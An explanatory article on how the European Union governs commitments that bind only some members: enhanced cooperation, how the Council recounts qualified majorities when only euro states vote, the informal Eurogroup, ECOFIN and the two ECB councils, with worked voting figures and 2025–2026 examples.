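# Who votes when only some members are bound: governing subsets inside a common institution

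## What is the problem of governing a subset inside a common institution?

International organisations often contain commitments that only some of their members have accepted. In the European Union (EU), for example, 21 of the 27 member states use the euro. The organisation as a whole is a common institution, whose council, assembly, secretariat, court and budget serve every member. The members that have accepted an extra commitment form a subset. A state inside the subset is a participant, and a member state outside it is a non-participant, or outsider. After the commitment is first signed, somebody still has to amend the rules, pay for enforcement and admit latecomers. If this work goes through the common institution's organs, the members must settle who votes on it.

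Suppose ten coastal states run a shipping organisation. Each state has one vote in its council, and a decision needs six votes. Six of the ten then promise one another that their ports will inspect every oil tanker before it sails. The other four decline, mostly because of the cost. The organisation's secretariat trains the inspectors, and its court hears disputes about them. A year later, someone proposes a stricter inspection standard. Four of the six participants favour it and two oppose it. All four outsiders also oppose it, because their shipowners use the six states' ports.

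### Two opposite wrongs

If all ten states vote, the proposal fails by four votes to six, although most of the states that would have to carry it out want it. The four outsiders and two participants also have enough votes to pass an inspection rule that the other four participants must obey and the outsiders may ignore. A state that will never have to apply a rule has little reason to care whether it is workable.

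Taking the vote away from the outsiders solves this problem, but it lets the subset make decisions that affect outsiders who have no say. Suppose the six, voting alone, close their ports to any tanker without an inspection certificate. The law in the four outsider states hasn't changed, but their shipowners must now pay for inspections or lose the trade. This is a spillover, an effect of a subset's decision on members outside the subset. According to Friends of Europe's *Defragmenting the Single Market through ‘Enhanced Cooperation’*, European countries outside a core group resent having to adopt, in practice, standards the core has decided, and they occasionally resort to obstruction or look for counter-alliances. So a subset that ignores spillovers may face the obstruction it hoped to avoid by voting alone.

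EU law addresses both wrongs in its rules on enhanced cooperation, a procedure by which at least nine member states use the EU's institutions to adopt law that binds only themselves. According to the Council of the EU's *Enhanced cooperation* (2026), the procedure exists for cases where the EU as a whole cannot agree within a reasonable period. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives both groups duties. Under its Article 327, in *Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions*, participants must respect the competences, rights and obligations of the states that stay out, and those states must not impede the participants in carrying out what they have agreed.

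Article 327 protects the rights of outsiders but does not mention their interests, and a decision can cost an outsider a good deal of money without infringing any right. Article 326 adds some protection by forbidding enhanced cooperation from creating a barrier to trade between member states or distorting competition between them. A real version of the tanker ban would probably face a legal challenge on that ground. But a court can review a decision only after it has been taken, and neither article specifies who takes it.

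### Seat, voice, vote and veto

When states argue about who should "take part" in a decision, they may mean any of four rights. A seat is membership of the body that decides. A voice is the right to attend, receive papers and speak, without a vote. A vote counts towards the majority the decision needs. A veto is the power to stop the decision alone.

Enhanced cooperation separates these rights. Under Article 20 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, all members of the Council, the body in which ministers from the national governments adopt laws, may join the deliberations, but only ministers from participating states vote. An outsider therefore keeps its seat and can still influence the decision by speaking. In the shipping case, an outsider could ask the six to recognise certificates from its own inspectors, and a participant that had not thought of this might agree.

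When a decision requires unanimity, any state with a vote can veto it. Article 330 in *Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions* counts only the participants' votes toward unanimity, so a non-participating state cannot veto the content of the subset's rules. Under Article 332, however, participants bear the costs of enhanced cooperation, apart from the institutions' administrative costs, unless all members of the Council unanimously decide otherwise. A non-participating state can therefore veto a change in who pays.

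Denying outsiders a vote on enhanced cooperation is also different from penalizing them, because the resulting rules do not bind them. Under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, the Council may suspend a state's voting rights as a penalty if the European Council finds that the state has seriously and persistently breached the Union's values. That state must still obey the rules on which it can no longer vote.

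### Four basic choices

The simplest arrangement is for everyone to vote on everything. This keeps the institution undivided and gives members some defence against spillovers. But members who would not be bound by a proposal can defeat it, as states with no inspection duties did with the tanker proposal.

If only participants vote, the same proposal passes by four votes to two. Only the states that must comply make the decision. The outsiders have to rely on their ability to argue their case, any legal protection they have and the participants' goodwill.

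A third arrangement, the double majority, requires both groups to agree. The stricter standard would then need the support of four of the six participants and three of the four outsiders, and it would fail because no outsider supports it. This arrangement protects outsiders, but it also lets any two of them block a measure that all six participants want.

The participants can instead found a separate body. They then decide among themselves, again by four votes to two, but they must provide their own staff, court and money, and the outsiders lose their seat and voice as well as their vote. The Schengen arrangement for abolishing border checks began this way in 1985, as an agreement that five states made outside the European Community's treaties, and became part of the EU's legal order in 1999. A milder version is the Eurogroup, in which the finance ministers of the states that use the euro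 meet informally on their own, without a separate legal system. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Council endorsed its creation in December 1997, and the ministers first met in June 1998, half a year before the currency existed.

The chance that a subset will go ahead can matter even if no subset forms. Bottner (2022) observes that the "threat" to proceed with a limited number of states has sometimes led to agreements that included all of them. In other cases a subset did form, and more states joined it later. A voting rule that gives outsiders too much influence would weaken this pressure, because a state could shape the result without being bound by it. But if the rule gave outsiders no protection, members might refuse to let any subset use the common organs.

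### The organs of the European Union

The EU has not made the same choice for all its organs. The table describes the six organs that matter here, based on the Treaty on European Union and the EU's guide *Set-up and location*. The Council, where national ministers meet, is easy to confuse with the European Council, where national leaders meet.

| Organ | What it does | Does it separate participants from outsiders? |
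|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers from the national governments adopt laws, usually jointly with the Parliament. | Yes. On enhanced cooperation and on matters that concern only the euro area, only participants vote. |
| European Council | Heads of state or government set the EU's general political direction. | Sometimes, as when it appoints the central bank's executive board. |
| European Commission | It proposes laws, manages the budget and checks that states apply EU law. | No. |
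| European Parliament | Its directly elected members represent the EU's citizens and adopt laws jointly with the Council. | No. All members vote. |
| Court of Justice | Its judges interpret EU law and rule on disputes about it. | No. |
| European Central Bank (ECB) | It sets interest rates for the euro area. | Yes. Governors from outside the euro area have no seat on its main decision-making body. |

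The separation appears mainly where people sit on behalf of a state or its central bank. Members of the Commission may not seek or take instructions from any government. The Court has one judge from each member state, but governments must choose judges whose independence is beyond doubt. On that view, a Swedish commissioner or judge who deals with a euro matter is not casting Sweden's vote, so there is no national vote to withhold. The Parliament, by contrast, represents citizens, and letting all its members vote on euro matters is more open to dispute.

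National leaders in the European Council, like ministers, can make decisions as a subset of members. When the European Council appoints the six members of the ECB's executive board, it meets "in euro area composition". According to the Council of the EU's *Appointment of the European Central Bank executive board*, at least 16 of the 21 euro states, representing at least 65% of the euro area's population, must vote in favour.

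The ECB goes further than the Council does by denying non-participants a seat. According to the ECB's *Governing Council*, the bank's main decision-making body consists of the six board members and the governors of the euro area's national central banks, so the head of Sweden's central bank is not a member. Even the governors who are members take turns holding voting rights, under a system that began when Lithuania adopted the euro in 2015.

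Central bank governors from countries outside the euro sit on a second ECB body, the *General Council*, which consists of the bank's president and vice-president and the governors from all 27 EU member states. It collects statistics, contributes to the bank's advisory work and helps to prepare newcomers' exchange rates for entry into the euro. It has no role in setting interest rates. The bank regards the council as transitional, and under the bank's statute it will dissolve once every member state has introduced the euro.

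### Who is inside the euro, and who is outside

Eleven states introduced the euro on 1 January 1999, and according to the Council of the EU, Bulgaria became the 21st member of the euro area on 1 January 2026. The six EU members outside the euro area at the end of 2026 are Czechia, Denmark, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Sweden. When ten countries joined the EU in May 2004, only 12 of its 25 members used the euro, and non-euro members remained the majority until Cyprus and Malta adopted the currency in January 2008. A rule for governing a subset may therefore have to work whether the subset is a minority or a large majority of the members.

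Five of the six outsiders have a derogation under EU law. Article 139 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* applies the term to states that the Council has not yet found to meet the conditions for adopting the euro. A derogation is temporary in principle, because these states must join once they qualify, but it lasts until the Council decides to end it. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) explained that the newer members' accession treaties gave them time to prepare but set no deadline.

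A "temporary" derogation can last decades. The European Commission's *Convergence Report 2026* (2026) describes one condition for adopting the euro as keeping the currency within the normal margins of the EU's exchange rate mechanism, which ties it to the euro, for at least two years without severe tensions. The ECB (2026) reported in June that none of the five currencies was in the mechanism. A government that does not want the euro can prolong its derogation by keeping its currency out.

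Sweden is the clearest case. Its voters rejected the euro in a 2003 referendum, and the question is still open. *Will Sweden join the euro?* (Pedersen, 2026) reports that the four parties of the incoming government agreed on 27 November 2026 to commission an inquiry into the advantages and disadvantages of joining. They set no date for a referendum or entry, and they hold only 136 of the 349 seats in parliament. The Liberals, one of the four parties, want a referendum in 2030, but the coalition's programme does not include it.

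Denmark has an opt-out that frees it from the duty to join the single currency. It notified the Council in November 1993 that it would not take part. Under EUR-Lex's *Protocol (No 16) on certain provisions relating to Denmark* (2016), only Denmark can start the procedure for ending its exemption, so the opt-out lasts for as long as Denmark wants it.

Denmark and the five states with a derogation have the same voting rights. The Danish protocol applies every treaty provision on derogations to Denmark, including Article 139, which suspends outsiders' votes in the Council on matters such as the use of the euro. But the five states are, on paper, future participants, and once they join they will have to follow the rules that the euro states adopted without their votes. They therefore have more reason than Denmark, which may never join, to want a say in drafting those rules.

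## How does the EU Council count votes when only some members take part?

Six of the EU's 27 member states are outside the euro. They keep their seats in the Council but cannot vote on some matters. On those matters, the Council calculates the required majority as if the other 21 states were its whole membership.

### The ordinary qualified majority

The Council adopts most EU laws by qualified majority. Under Article 16(4) of the Treaty on European Union, a proposal passes if at least 55% of the member states support it and those states contain at least 65% of the EU's population. With 27 members, at least 15 must agree. Requiring that many states stops a few large countries from outvoting the rest, while the population requirement stops many small countries from outvoting the large ones.

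A blocking minority must also include at least four states, which makes it harder for large states to block proposals. If fewer than four states oppose a proposal, it passes even when its supporters represent less than 65% of the population. Germany, France and Italy together have 46.8% of the EU's population, but they cannot defeat a proposal that the other 24 states support.

According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, an abstention counts as a vote against. In July 2025 the Council approved a law on the interpretation of the Energy Charter Treaty, an agreement that protects energy investments. According to the Council's minutes, Hungary voted against and Czechia, France, Malta and Austria abstained, so 22 states supported the law and five in effect opposed it. An abstaining state, unlike a state with no vote, still counts in the total from which the Council calculates its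 55% and 65% thresholds.

The required share of states rises to 72%, or 20 of 27, when the proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the High Representative, who runs the EU's foreign policy. The required share of population stays at 65%.

These thresholds matter more than they used to, although governments still agree most of the time. In *A year of Council votes*, von Ondarza (2026) counted 97 public votes between July 2025 and July 2026. Of these, 52 were unanimous, 19 had abstentions but no votes against, and 26 had at least one vote against. He found less consensus than in earlier years, but cautions that the Council never publicly rejects a proposal, because governments usually vote only after they have negotiated broad agreement. So the thresholds probably mainly affect the negotiations before the vote, when a minister who knows that a proposal can pass without her has less reason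 to hold out.

### Taking the outsiders out of the count

Article 238(3) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* applies whenever the treaties leave some members without a vote. It keeps the thresholds of 55% of states and 65% of population but counts only the participating states and their population.

Without this recalculation, the outsiders would keep much of their power to obstruct. If only the 21 euro states voted under the usual thresholds, the six outsiders would in effect be counted as voting against every proposal. A proposal would still need the support of states with 293.9 million of the euro area's 358.6 million people. Germany or France could then defeat it alone, since each has more than 64.7 million people, the difference between those two figures.

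Article 238(3) also replaces the fixed minimum of four states in a blocking minority with a formula. The minimum becomes the smallest number of participating states that together contain more than 35% of the participating states' population, plus one. If fewer states oppose a proposal, it passes.

The 72% majority also has a version for subsets. Appointing the ECB's executive board, for example, takes 16 of the 21 euro states, which is 72% rounded up to a whole number of states. But the articles on the euro most relevant here refer only to the 55% version. Article 330, on enhanced cooperation, refers to both, so the majority it requires depends on who made the proposal.

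Under Article 330 in *Institutional and Financial Provisions*, only the participating members' votes count toward unanimity. Under Article 238(4), an abstention does not prevent unanimity, so a participant that dislikes a measure can abstain and let the others adopt it.

### The numbers for three groups

The Council updates its population figures every January. The table below uses the 2026 figures from *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) and assumes the Commission has made the proposal. The group of 24 is an enhanced cooperation that Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia have not joined.

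| | All 27 states | 21 euro states | Group of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total population | 452.2 million | 358.6 million | 426.2 million |
| States needed (55%) | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| Population needed (65%) | 293.9 million | 233.1 million | 277.1 million |
| Population needed to block (more than 35%) | 158.3 million | 125.5 million | 149.2 million |
| Fewest states that can block on population | 4 | 3 | 3 |
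| States that can block by number alone | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Germany's share of the population | 18.5% | 23.3% | 19.6% |

The number of states needed to adopt a law does not shrink in exact proportion to the group, because the Council has to round up. A group of 24 needs 14 states, or 58%, while the full membership needs 15, or just under 56%. Enhanced cooperation requires at least nine states, and in a group of that size five governments can adopt a law if they represent 65% of the nine states' population.

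The minimum for a blocking minority falls from four states to three because Germany and France together have more than 35% of the population in both smaller groups. Their 152.1 million people make up 33.6% of the EU, 42.4% of the euro area and 35.7% of the group of 24. The formula takes the smallest number of states that can pass 35%, which is two in both smaller groups, and adds one. Germany, France and Italy can therefore block a vote of the euro states, although they cannot block a vote of all 27 by themselves.

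The Council's website misleadingly describes the 35% as a share of the EU's population even when only some states vote, whereas Article 238 refers to the population of the participating states. If the website were right, Germany and France together would fall short of 35% in both smaller groups, and the minimum needed to block a decision would stay at four states.

### Who gains among the participants

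Leaving out the six non-euro states raises every participant's share of the population by the same proportion, about 26%. Malta's share rises only from 0.13% to 0.16%, but Germany's rises by almost five percentage points, while the share needed for a blocking minority stays at 35%. To block on population in a vote of all 27, Germany needs at least three partners with about 74.8 million people together. In a euro vote, it needs two partners with just over 42 million, so one of France, Italy or Spain plus any other euro state would be enough.

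Large states can also pass measures more easily when only euro states vote. Germany, France, Italy and Spain have 57.7% of the EU's population but 72.7% of the euro area's. If they agree on a euro measure, they meet the population test, and any eight other euro states can complete the majority. The remaining 17 euro states together cannot block the measure on population. In a vote of all 27 members, the other 23 states could block it, because they have 42.3% of the population.

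Small states gain something too, because it takes fewer of them to block a measure by number alone. The ten smallest euro states contain only 7% of the euro area's people, but a measure fails if all ten oppose it. In the full Council, blocking by number takes 13 states, and the 13 smallest contain 9.6% of the EU's people.

The result is less clear for a middle-sized state. The Netherlands' share rises from 4.0% to 5.1%, but Sweden, Denmark and Poland can no longer help it block a proposal. Whether it gains or loses depends on how often it would have sided with them.

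Confining the vote to participants changes the balance among them, and the change depends on which members stay out as well as how many. If Germany and France both take part, together they exceed 35% of the participating population only if the outsiders have more than about 17.5 million people. Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia have 25.9 million. If Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta stayed out instead, with 2.2 million, the group would still have 24 members, but a blocking minority would need four states. An organisation that gave each member one equal vote would mostly avoid this shift, since every participant's weight would rise by the same amount.

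### Which matters belong to the euro states

Who votes on a proposal depends on its legal basis, the treaty article that gives the EU the power to adopt it. Two articles cover most cases involving the euro.

Article 136 lets the Council adopt extra measures for the euro states alone, to tighten surveillance of their budgets or set economic policy guidelines for them. According to *Provisions specific to Member States whose currency is the euro*, only those states vote on such measures. Their guidelines must still be compatible with those for the whole Union, and they cannot use Article 136 to replace the treaty protocol on excessive deficits, which also applies to states outside the euro.

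Article 139 removes outsiders from powers found elsewhere in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*. Its second paragraph lists ten sets of provisions that do not apply to them, and its fourth paragraph suspends their votes on the measures concerned. Much of the list is about the currency itself, including the issue and use of the euro, the central banks' monetary tasks and agreements on exchange rates. It also covers:

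- appointments to the ECB's executive board;
- the parts of the EU's economic guidelines that concern the euro area generally;
- the means of forcing a state to correct an excessive deficit;
- the euro's representation and common positions in international financial institutions.

In all these cases, outsiders have no vote because the rules do not apply to them. The fourth paragraph also suspends their votes on budget recommendations to euro states and on most other steps against a euro state's excessive deficit, even though outsiders too have a duty to avoid such deficits.

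Article 139 does not take away the euro states' votes when the Council deals with the deficit of a state outside the euro. So France can vote on a recommendation about Romania's budget, but Romania cannot vote on one about France's. One possible defence is that states sharing a currency are more exposed to one another's debts. That would explain why euro states should judge each other, but not why they should also judge Romania while Romania has no say over them. On budgets, the Council therefore does not consistently give the vote to the states that a rule binds.

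### Where the outsiders keep their vote

Article 139 lists most of Article 127, on the tasks of the central banks, but leaves out paragraph 6, which lets the Council decide unanimously to give the ECB tasks in supervising banks. All 27 states vote on this, so a single state outside the euro can veto a new task for the ECB, even though it has no seat on the ECB's main decision-making body.

The admission of new members to the euro is also missing from the list. Article 140 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* sets out three steps, each with its own voters. First, the euro states make a recommendation by qualified majority within six months of the Commission's proposal. The whole Council then decides whether the candidate meets the conditions. Finally, the euro states and the candidate unanimously fix the rate at which the euro will replace the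 national currency.

Bulgaria went through these steps in 2025, when 20 states used the euro. The recommendation needed the votes of at least 11 of them, representing at least 65% of their population. On 8 July all 27 finance ministers voted on the admission, and BTA's *Bulgaria Clears Last Hurdle to Eurozone Entry on January 1, 2026* reports that they approved it unanimously. The 20 euro states and Bulgaria had to agree unanimously on the conversion rate, so Bulgaria could veto its own rate before it had joined.

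There is a case for giving the outsiders a vote on admission. The decision ends one member's exemption under a treaty that all 27 have signed, and the other outsiders may later face the same test, so they have an interest in the Council applying the conditions evenly. The Council can act only after receiving a recommendation from the euro states, which will have to share a currency with the newcomer, but Article 140 does not oblige the Council to follow it.

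Enhanced cooperation has edges of its own, since outsiders keep some votes on authorising a subset and on paying for it.

### The same Council with different voters

All of this can happen within the existing Council. Formal votes on euro matters take place in ECOFIN, the Council's meetings of finance ministers from all 27 states, even if the euro ministers have already discussed the matter in the Eurogroup. The June 2025 minutes of the Council of the EU (2025) list the euro states' recommendation on Bulgaria as one part of an ordinary agenda item, which began with an exchange of views on the reports about candidates' readiness. The next item concerned payments from the EU's recovery fund. The set of voters changed during the meeting without anyone having to leave the room.

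The Council of the EU (2025) reports that ministers at the July meeting discussed proposals for a possible digital euro and for protecting access to cash. Measures on the use of the euro are on the Article 139 list, but the full Council held the debate, and did so in public.

The same Council secretariat serves every meeting and drafts the minutes. A vote by 21 states produces a Council act in the usual form, published in the Official Journal like any other.

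Sharing a meeting would give outsiders plenty of chances to delay things if the ordinary procedure applied without changes. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2009) deals with this in an annex. On a matter where it has no vote, a state cannot:

- insist on removing an item that ministers were about to approve without discussion;
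- ask for a vote;
- cast a vote on behalf of an absent participant;
- oppose discussion because an amendment is missing in its language.

A non-participating state's vote also does not count on related procedural decisions, such as adding a late item to the agenda. The quorum counts only participants, so the Council can vote on a euro measure when 11 of the 21 euro states are present, regardless of how many other states attend. Non-participating states can still propose agenda items and have their statements entered in the minutes.

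An outsider can also chair the meeting. The presidency of the Council rotates every six months, and Denmark, which has an opt-out from the euro, held it in the second half of 2025. A Danish minister therefore signed the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/1407* (2025), which admitted Bulgaria to the euro. The chair draws up the provisional agenda and normally decides when to call a vote, so an outsider could try to stall a euro measure. Under the rules of procedure, however, a participant or the Commission can ask for a vote, and the chair must hold one if a majority agrees, not counting the outsiders' votes.

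## Who decides on the euro: the Eurogroup, ECOFIN or the European Central Bank?

In law, the European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the euro area, and the Council, usually meeting as ECOFIN, adopts the measures on which only euro states vote. The Eurogroup, where the euro states' finance ministers meet on their own, adopts no measures. In practice, ministers often settle a euro question in the Eurogroup one afternoon and approve the result in ECOFIN the next morning. Ministers from non-euro states attend the ECOFIN meeting but usually not the Eurogroup discussion before it.

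### The compromise of 1997

The Eurogroup grew out of a disagreement between France and Germany. *Vanishing Act* (Braun and Hübner 2019), a study for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, traces the Eurogroup to France's wish for a *gouvernement économique*, a political body that would work alongside the new European Central Bank (ECB) and coordinate national budgets. Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then the French finance minister, argued that citizens would otherwise hold the ECB alone responsible for growth and jobs, although its task was to keep prices stable. Germany feared that such a body would threaten the bank's independence.

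Britain, Denmark and Sweden, which were staying out of the euro, had a different objection. They thought a powerful body for euro ministers would sideline ECOFIN, and they vetoed the French proposal. In December 1997, after negotiations mainly between Britain and France, Tony Blair accepted a compromise. Under it, the euro ministers could meet informally to discuss their shared responsibilities for the currency. Matters of common interest would go to the ministers of all member states, and only ECOFIN could take formal decisions.

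The Eurogroup's informality, which critics now attack, therefore began partly as a way to protect countries outside the euro. Because the Eurogroup cannot adopt law, it has to bring its agreements back to ECOFIN, where every member state can take part in the discussion. But the compromise did not stop euro ministers from deciding their positions before ECOFIN met.

In 2004 the Eurogroup's members chose their first permanent president and wrote down their working methods, which they did not publish until 2017. Protocol 14 of the Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, recognises the meetings as informal and lets the ministers elect a president for two and a half years, but gives them no power to adopt legal acts. An EU protocol has the same legal force as the treaties, so the group's informal status is set by treaty law.

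According to the Council of the EU's *How the Eurogroup works*, the ministers usually meet once a month, the day before ECOFIN meets. The Commission, the ECB and the head of the euro states' rescue fund also attend. The discussions are confidential, but the Eurogroup's president holds a press conference afterwards and reports to ECOFIN.

### One decision, from draft to vote

Every year the Council adopts a recommendation that advises the euro states on economic policy, including budgets, labour markets and investment. The Council of the EU's *Draft Council Recommendation on the economic policy of the euro area* (2026) is based on Article 136, so only the 21 euro states may vote on it.

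The Commission presented its draft in November 2025, and most of the bargaining then took place among officials. The Eurogroup Working Group consists of senior finance ministry officials from the euro states and representatives of the Commission and the ECB. Its national members also sit on the Economic and Financial Committee, which prepares ECOFIN's work and includes all 27 states. According to Braun and Hübner, a secretariat that serves both groups usually collects the euro states' written comments, looks for common ground, and revises the draft until only a few disputed passages remain for ministers.

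Member states outside the euro had a say in some of this work. The EU's employment and social protection committees, on which all member states sit, agreed a few changes to the text on 9 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Employment and social aspects of the 2026 Recommendation* (2026). The Economic and Financial Committee and the Working Group accepted the changes. The Council's secretariat sent the resulting text to the national delegations on 6 February, ten days before the euro ministers discussed it.

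Ministers from non-euro countries were absent when the Eurogroup discussed the text on 16 February. In *Remarks by Kyriakos Pierrakakis following the Eurogroup meeting of 16 February 2026* (2026), the group's president, who is also Greece's finance minister, called it a short item and said the ministers had agreed on the draft. They then discussed the international role of the euro, and their non-euro colleagues joined them afterwards.

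The next morning the recommendation was item 9 on the Council of the EU's *Provisional Agenda* (2026) for ECOFIN. The agenda marks the items on which a minister may request a vote, and the recommendation is not marked. The ministers approved the text that day but left its formal adoption until later.

According to the Council of the EU's *Council Recommendation on the economic policy of the euro area* (2026), the European Council endorsed the text on 19 March. On 10 April the secretariat proposed adopting it as an "A" item, which the Council passes without debate. The restriction on voting applies at this last step, after everyone has finished negotiating. Ministers of any portfolio can pass an "A" item, so the formal decision need not take place in ECOFIN.

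| Stage | Who takes part | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Employment and social committees, 9 December | All 27 states | Propose changes |
| Officials' preparation, completed by 6 February | All 27 in the Economic and Financial Committee; 21 in the Working Group | Comment in the committee, then read the resulting text |
| Ambassadors, 10 February | All 27 | Speak |
| Eurogroup, 16 February | 21 euro states | Hear the result afterwards |
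| ECOFIN, 17 February | All 27 | Attend and speak |
| European Council, 19 March | All 27 leaders | Join in the endorsement |
| Formal adoption, proposed on 10 April | All 27 may attend; 21 may vote | Attend without a vote |

Non-euro countries could read this recommendation early and comment on it several times. They did not take part in the euro ministers' private discussion, but in this case officials had already done most of the work on the text. It is also not binding, so governments had less reason to fight over it than over a rescue loan or an appointment.

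The Eurogroup's part in choosing the ECB's vice-president in January 2026 mattered more, because it reduced the field to one candidate before the formal appointment. ECO News' *ECB. Centeno congratulates Boris Vujčić but calls for greater Portuguese representation* (2026) reports that the ministers voted in three rounds and that Croatia's Boris Vujčić defeated Finland's Olli Rehn in the last. The European Council makes the appointment on the Council's recommendation. Countries outside the euro have no vote at that stage either, and because they were absent from the Eurogroup, they could not comment while there was still more than one candidate.

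### When the Eurogroup opens its doors

Some Eurogroup meetings have a second part, the "inclusive format", open to the ministers of all member states. The Council of the EU's *Eurogroup* (2017) describes an early example from November 2017, when ministers from 27 states met to prepare a summit on the future of the monetary union.

According to the programme in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Eurogroup meeting of 7 July and Economic and Financial Affairs Council* (2025), only the euro area's finance ministers were to discuss budget policy, the euro's international role and Bulgaria's admission. The digital euro and capital markets were left for an inclusive session, with ministers from all EU countries. In February 2026 the inclusive session dealt with global economic imbalances, and Canada's finance minister joined as a guest.

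According to the Council of the EU's *Eurogroup* (2026), the inclusive part of the November 2026 meeting covered defence financing and joint procurement, with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte. The summary lists the digital euro and the candidates for the ECB presidency separately, so ministers from outside the euro area seem to have joined the Eurogroup's talks on the digital euro in July 2025 but not in November 2026. Their access depends on an invitation because the Eurogroup's president sets the agenda, whereas they attend ECOFIN by right.

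All 27 finance ministers can already meet in ECOFIN. The Eurogroup's inclusive format is attractive because they can speak in confidence, without detailed minutes or a formal decision. That may help a country outside the euro persuade the others, but it also makes it harder to show later that they ignored its objections.

Countries outside the euro can have more influence when a matter returns to the Council. Poland and Denmark, neither of which uses the euro, held the Council presidency during 2025 and worked on the digital euro. In September Paschal Donohoe, then the Eurogroup's president, thanked the non-euro countries for their commitment. According to the Council of the EU, he expected ministers' discussion of limits on digital euro holdings to continue in ECOFIN.

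### Can anyone sue the Eurogroup?

The Eurogroup's informality also affects who can challenge its agreements. In 2012 several Cypriot banks ran into trouble, and Cyprus asked the Eurogroup's president for financial assistance. The 2013 rescue came with a restructuring of the banks in which many depositors, shareholders and bondholders lost money. Some of them sued the Council, the Commission, the ECB and the Eurogroup for damages. In 2018 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, accepted that they could bring a claim against the Eurogroup but found they had no right to compensation.

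In December 2020, the Court of Justice overturned the finding about the Eurogroup in *Chrysostomides*. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Press Release No 160/20* (2020) explains that the EU is liable only for the conduct of its own institutions and bodies. The judges held that the Eurogroup is not one of them, describing it as an informal, intergovernmental forum that is not a configuration of the Council. It has no powers of its own and cannot punish a government for breaking a political agreement.

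The judges held that people still have legal protection. Someone harmed by a Eurogroup agreement can sue the EU institutions that carry it out, such as the Council or the ECB. The Commission must also ensure that the agreement complies with EU law, and the EU may be liable if the Commission fails to act.

This protection has a gap when a national government carries out the agreement. In the same judgment, the Court held that claimants could not sue over the Council's instruction to convert uninsured deposits at the Bank of Cyprus into shares, because the Council had left Cyprus considerable discretion over how to do it. The depositors could therefore hold neither the Eurogroup nor the Council liable for the conversion. Dobre (2025) argues that EU law should treat the Eurogroup as an institution at least for the purpose of such claims. A non-euro state harmed by a Eurogroup agreement would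 probably face the same difficulty, since it too would have to find an act of an EU institution to challenge.

### Accountability and the case for informality

Braun and Hübner conclude that the Eurogroup as a body is accountable to no one. Each minister answers to a national parliament, but Braun and Hübner argue that this is enough only if the group decides unanimously, its members have roughly equal bargaining power, and parliaments care about decisions that affect other countries as well as their own. In their view, the Eurogroup had not met these conditions in recent years. In 2015, for example, Greece's request to extend its rescue programme stayed off the Eurogroup's agenda because Germany opposed it, although the group's president and the Commission were willing to discuss it.

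The same ministers also govern the European Stability Mechanism, a rescue fund that the euro states set up by a separate treaty. When they act as its board, often on the same day and in the same room as a Eurogroup meeting, the EU's transparency rules do not apply to them. In 2016 the Eurogroup began to publish annotated agendas, summaries of its results and many of its documents, but it refused to do the same for the Working Group, where officials settle most of the details. Braun and Hübner recommended making the Eurogroup a formal body with a full-time president and compulsory hearings in the European Parliament.

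Policymakers interviewed about the Eurogroup defended its confidentiality as necessary for reaching agreement. Each minister brings only one colleague to the Eurogroup, while more than 100 people attend an ECOFIN meeting. The small, private setting lets a minister give up a national demand without a large audience.

Braun and Hübner reply that confidentiality also lets large states put pressure on small ones. They are probably right, especially when a small state needs a loan. But their account of ECOFIN suggests that a more formal Eurogroup might move its real discussions elsewhere. After 2008, ECOFIN's informal breakfasts became the main place for coordinating economic policy. A breakfast often lasted as long as three hours, while the official meeting that followed lasted only one.

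Making the Eurogroup formal would also be risky for states outside the euro. If it gained power to adopt decisions, it would closely resemble the body that Britain, Denmark and Sweden rejected in 1997. Braun and Hübner's proposal for a public register of documents looks safer, particularly if it covers the Working Group. Outsiders would learn earlier what the euro states were discussing, and ECOFIN would keep its legal role.

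### The six largest economies

In early 2026 six governments started another informal group, the E6. To Vima lists its members as France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, the EU's six largest economies. Reuters' *EU countries must not hide behind national interests, German minister says* (2026) describes the group as an attempt to speed up decisions, and reports that its next meeting would discuss the role of the euro and the efficiency of defence investment.

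The euro's international role was also on the Eurogroup's agenda the day that report appeared, and this overlap is the main reason to think the E6 could weaken the Eurogroup. The E6 excludes 16 euro states but includes Poland, which cannot vote on euro measures. The five E6 members that use the euro have about 78% of the euro area's population. If they agree on a measure, they need only seven more states to pass it in the Council, and the other 16 cannot pass anything against them. A small euro state might arrive at the Eurogroup and find that the large ones have already made a deal, much as Denmark and Sweden feared would happen to them in ECOFIN.

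Germany's finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, presented the initiative to the Eurogroup on 16 February. According to Pierrakakis, Klingbeil described the format as informal and temporary, and said it was meant to bring governments closer together on priorities the EU was already discussing. The Council of the EU's *Eurogroup, 16 February 2026* (2026) places this briefing in the inclusive part of the meeting, so ministers from all member states could hear it.

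This defence has some merit. Large states would consult one another anyway, and the E6 cannot adopt any measure without the support of others. If it helps France and Germany resolve a disagreement that has held up everyone else, small states may benefit too. But calling the E6 informal is not very reassuring, because the Eurogroup is also informal and now holds ballots on who should help run the central bank. The E6 would do more damage if its members began bringing finished texts to the Eurogroup and refused to reopen them.

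### Two councils at the central bank

All EU finance ministers can take part in ECOFIN's discussions of the euro, but only those from euro countries vote on measures that bind only those countries. The ECB instead excludes central bank governors from countries outside the euro from its Governing Council. They sit only on the General Council, which has no say over interest rates. The ECB's statute requires the bank's president to inform the General Council of the Governing Council's decisions, so these governors learn what was decided but take no part in the debate.

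This clean separation suits a body that decides often and handles information that could move financial markets. It also makes sense for Sweden, which sets its own interest rates. It suits Denmark less well, because Denmark ties the krone to the euro. Its central bank usually has to follow the ECB's rate changes, although its governor cannot discuss or vote on them.

### Joining banking supervision without joining the euro

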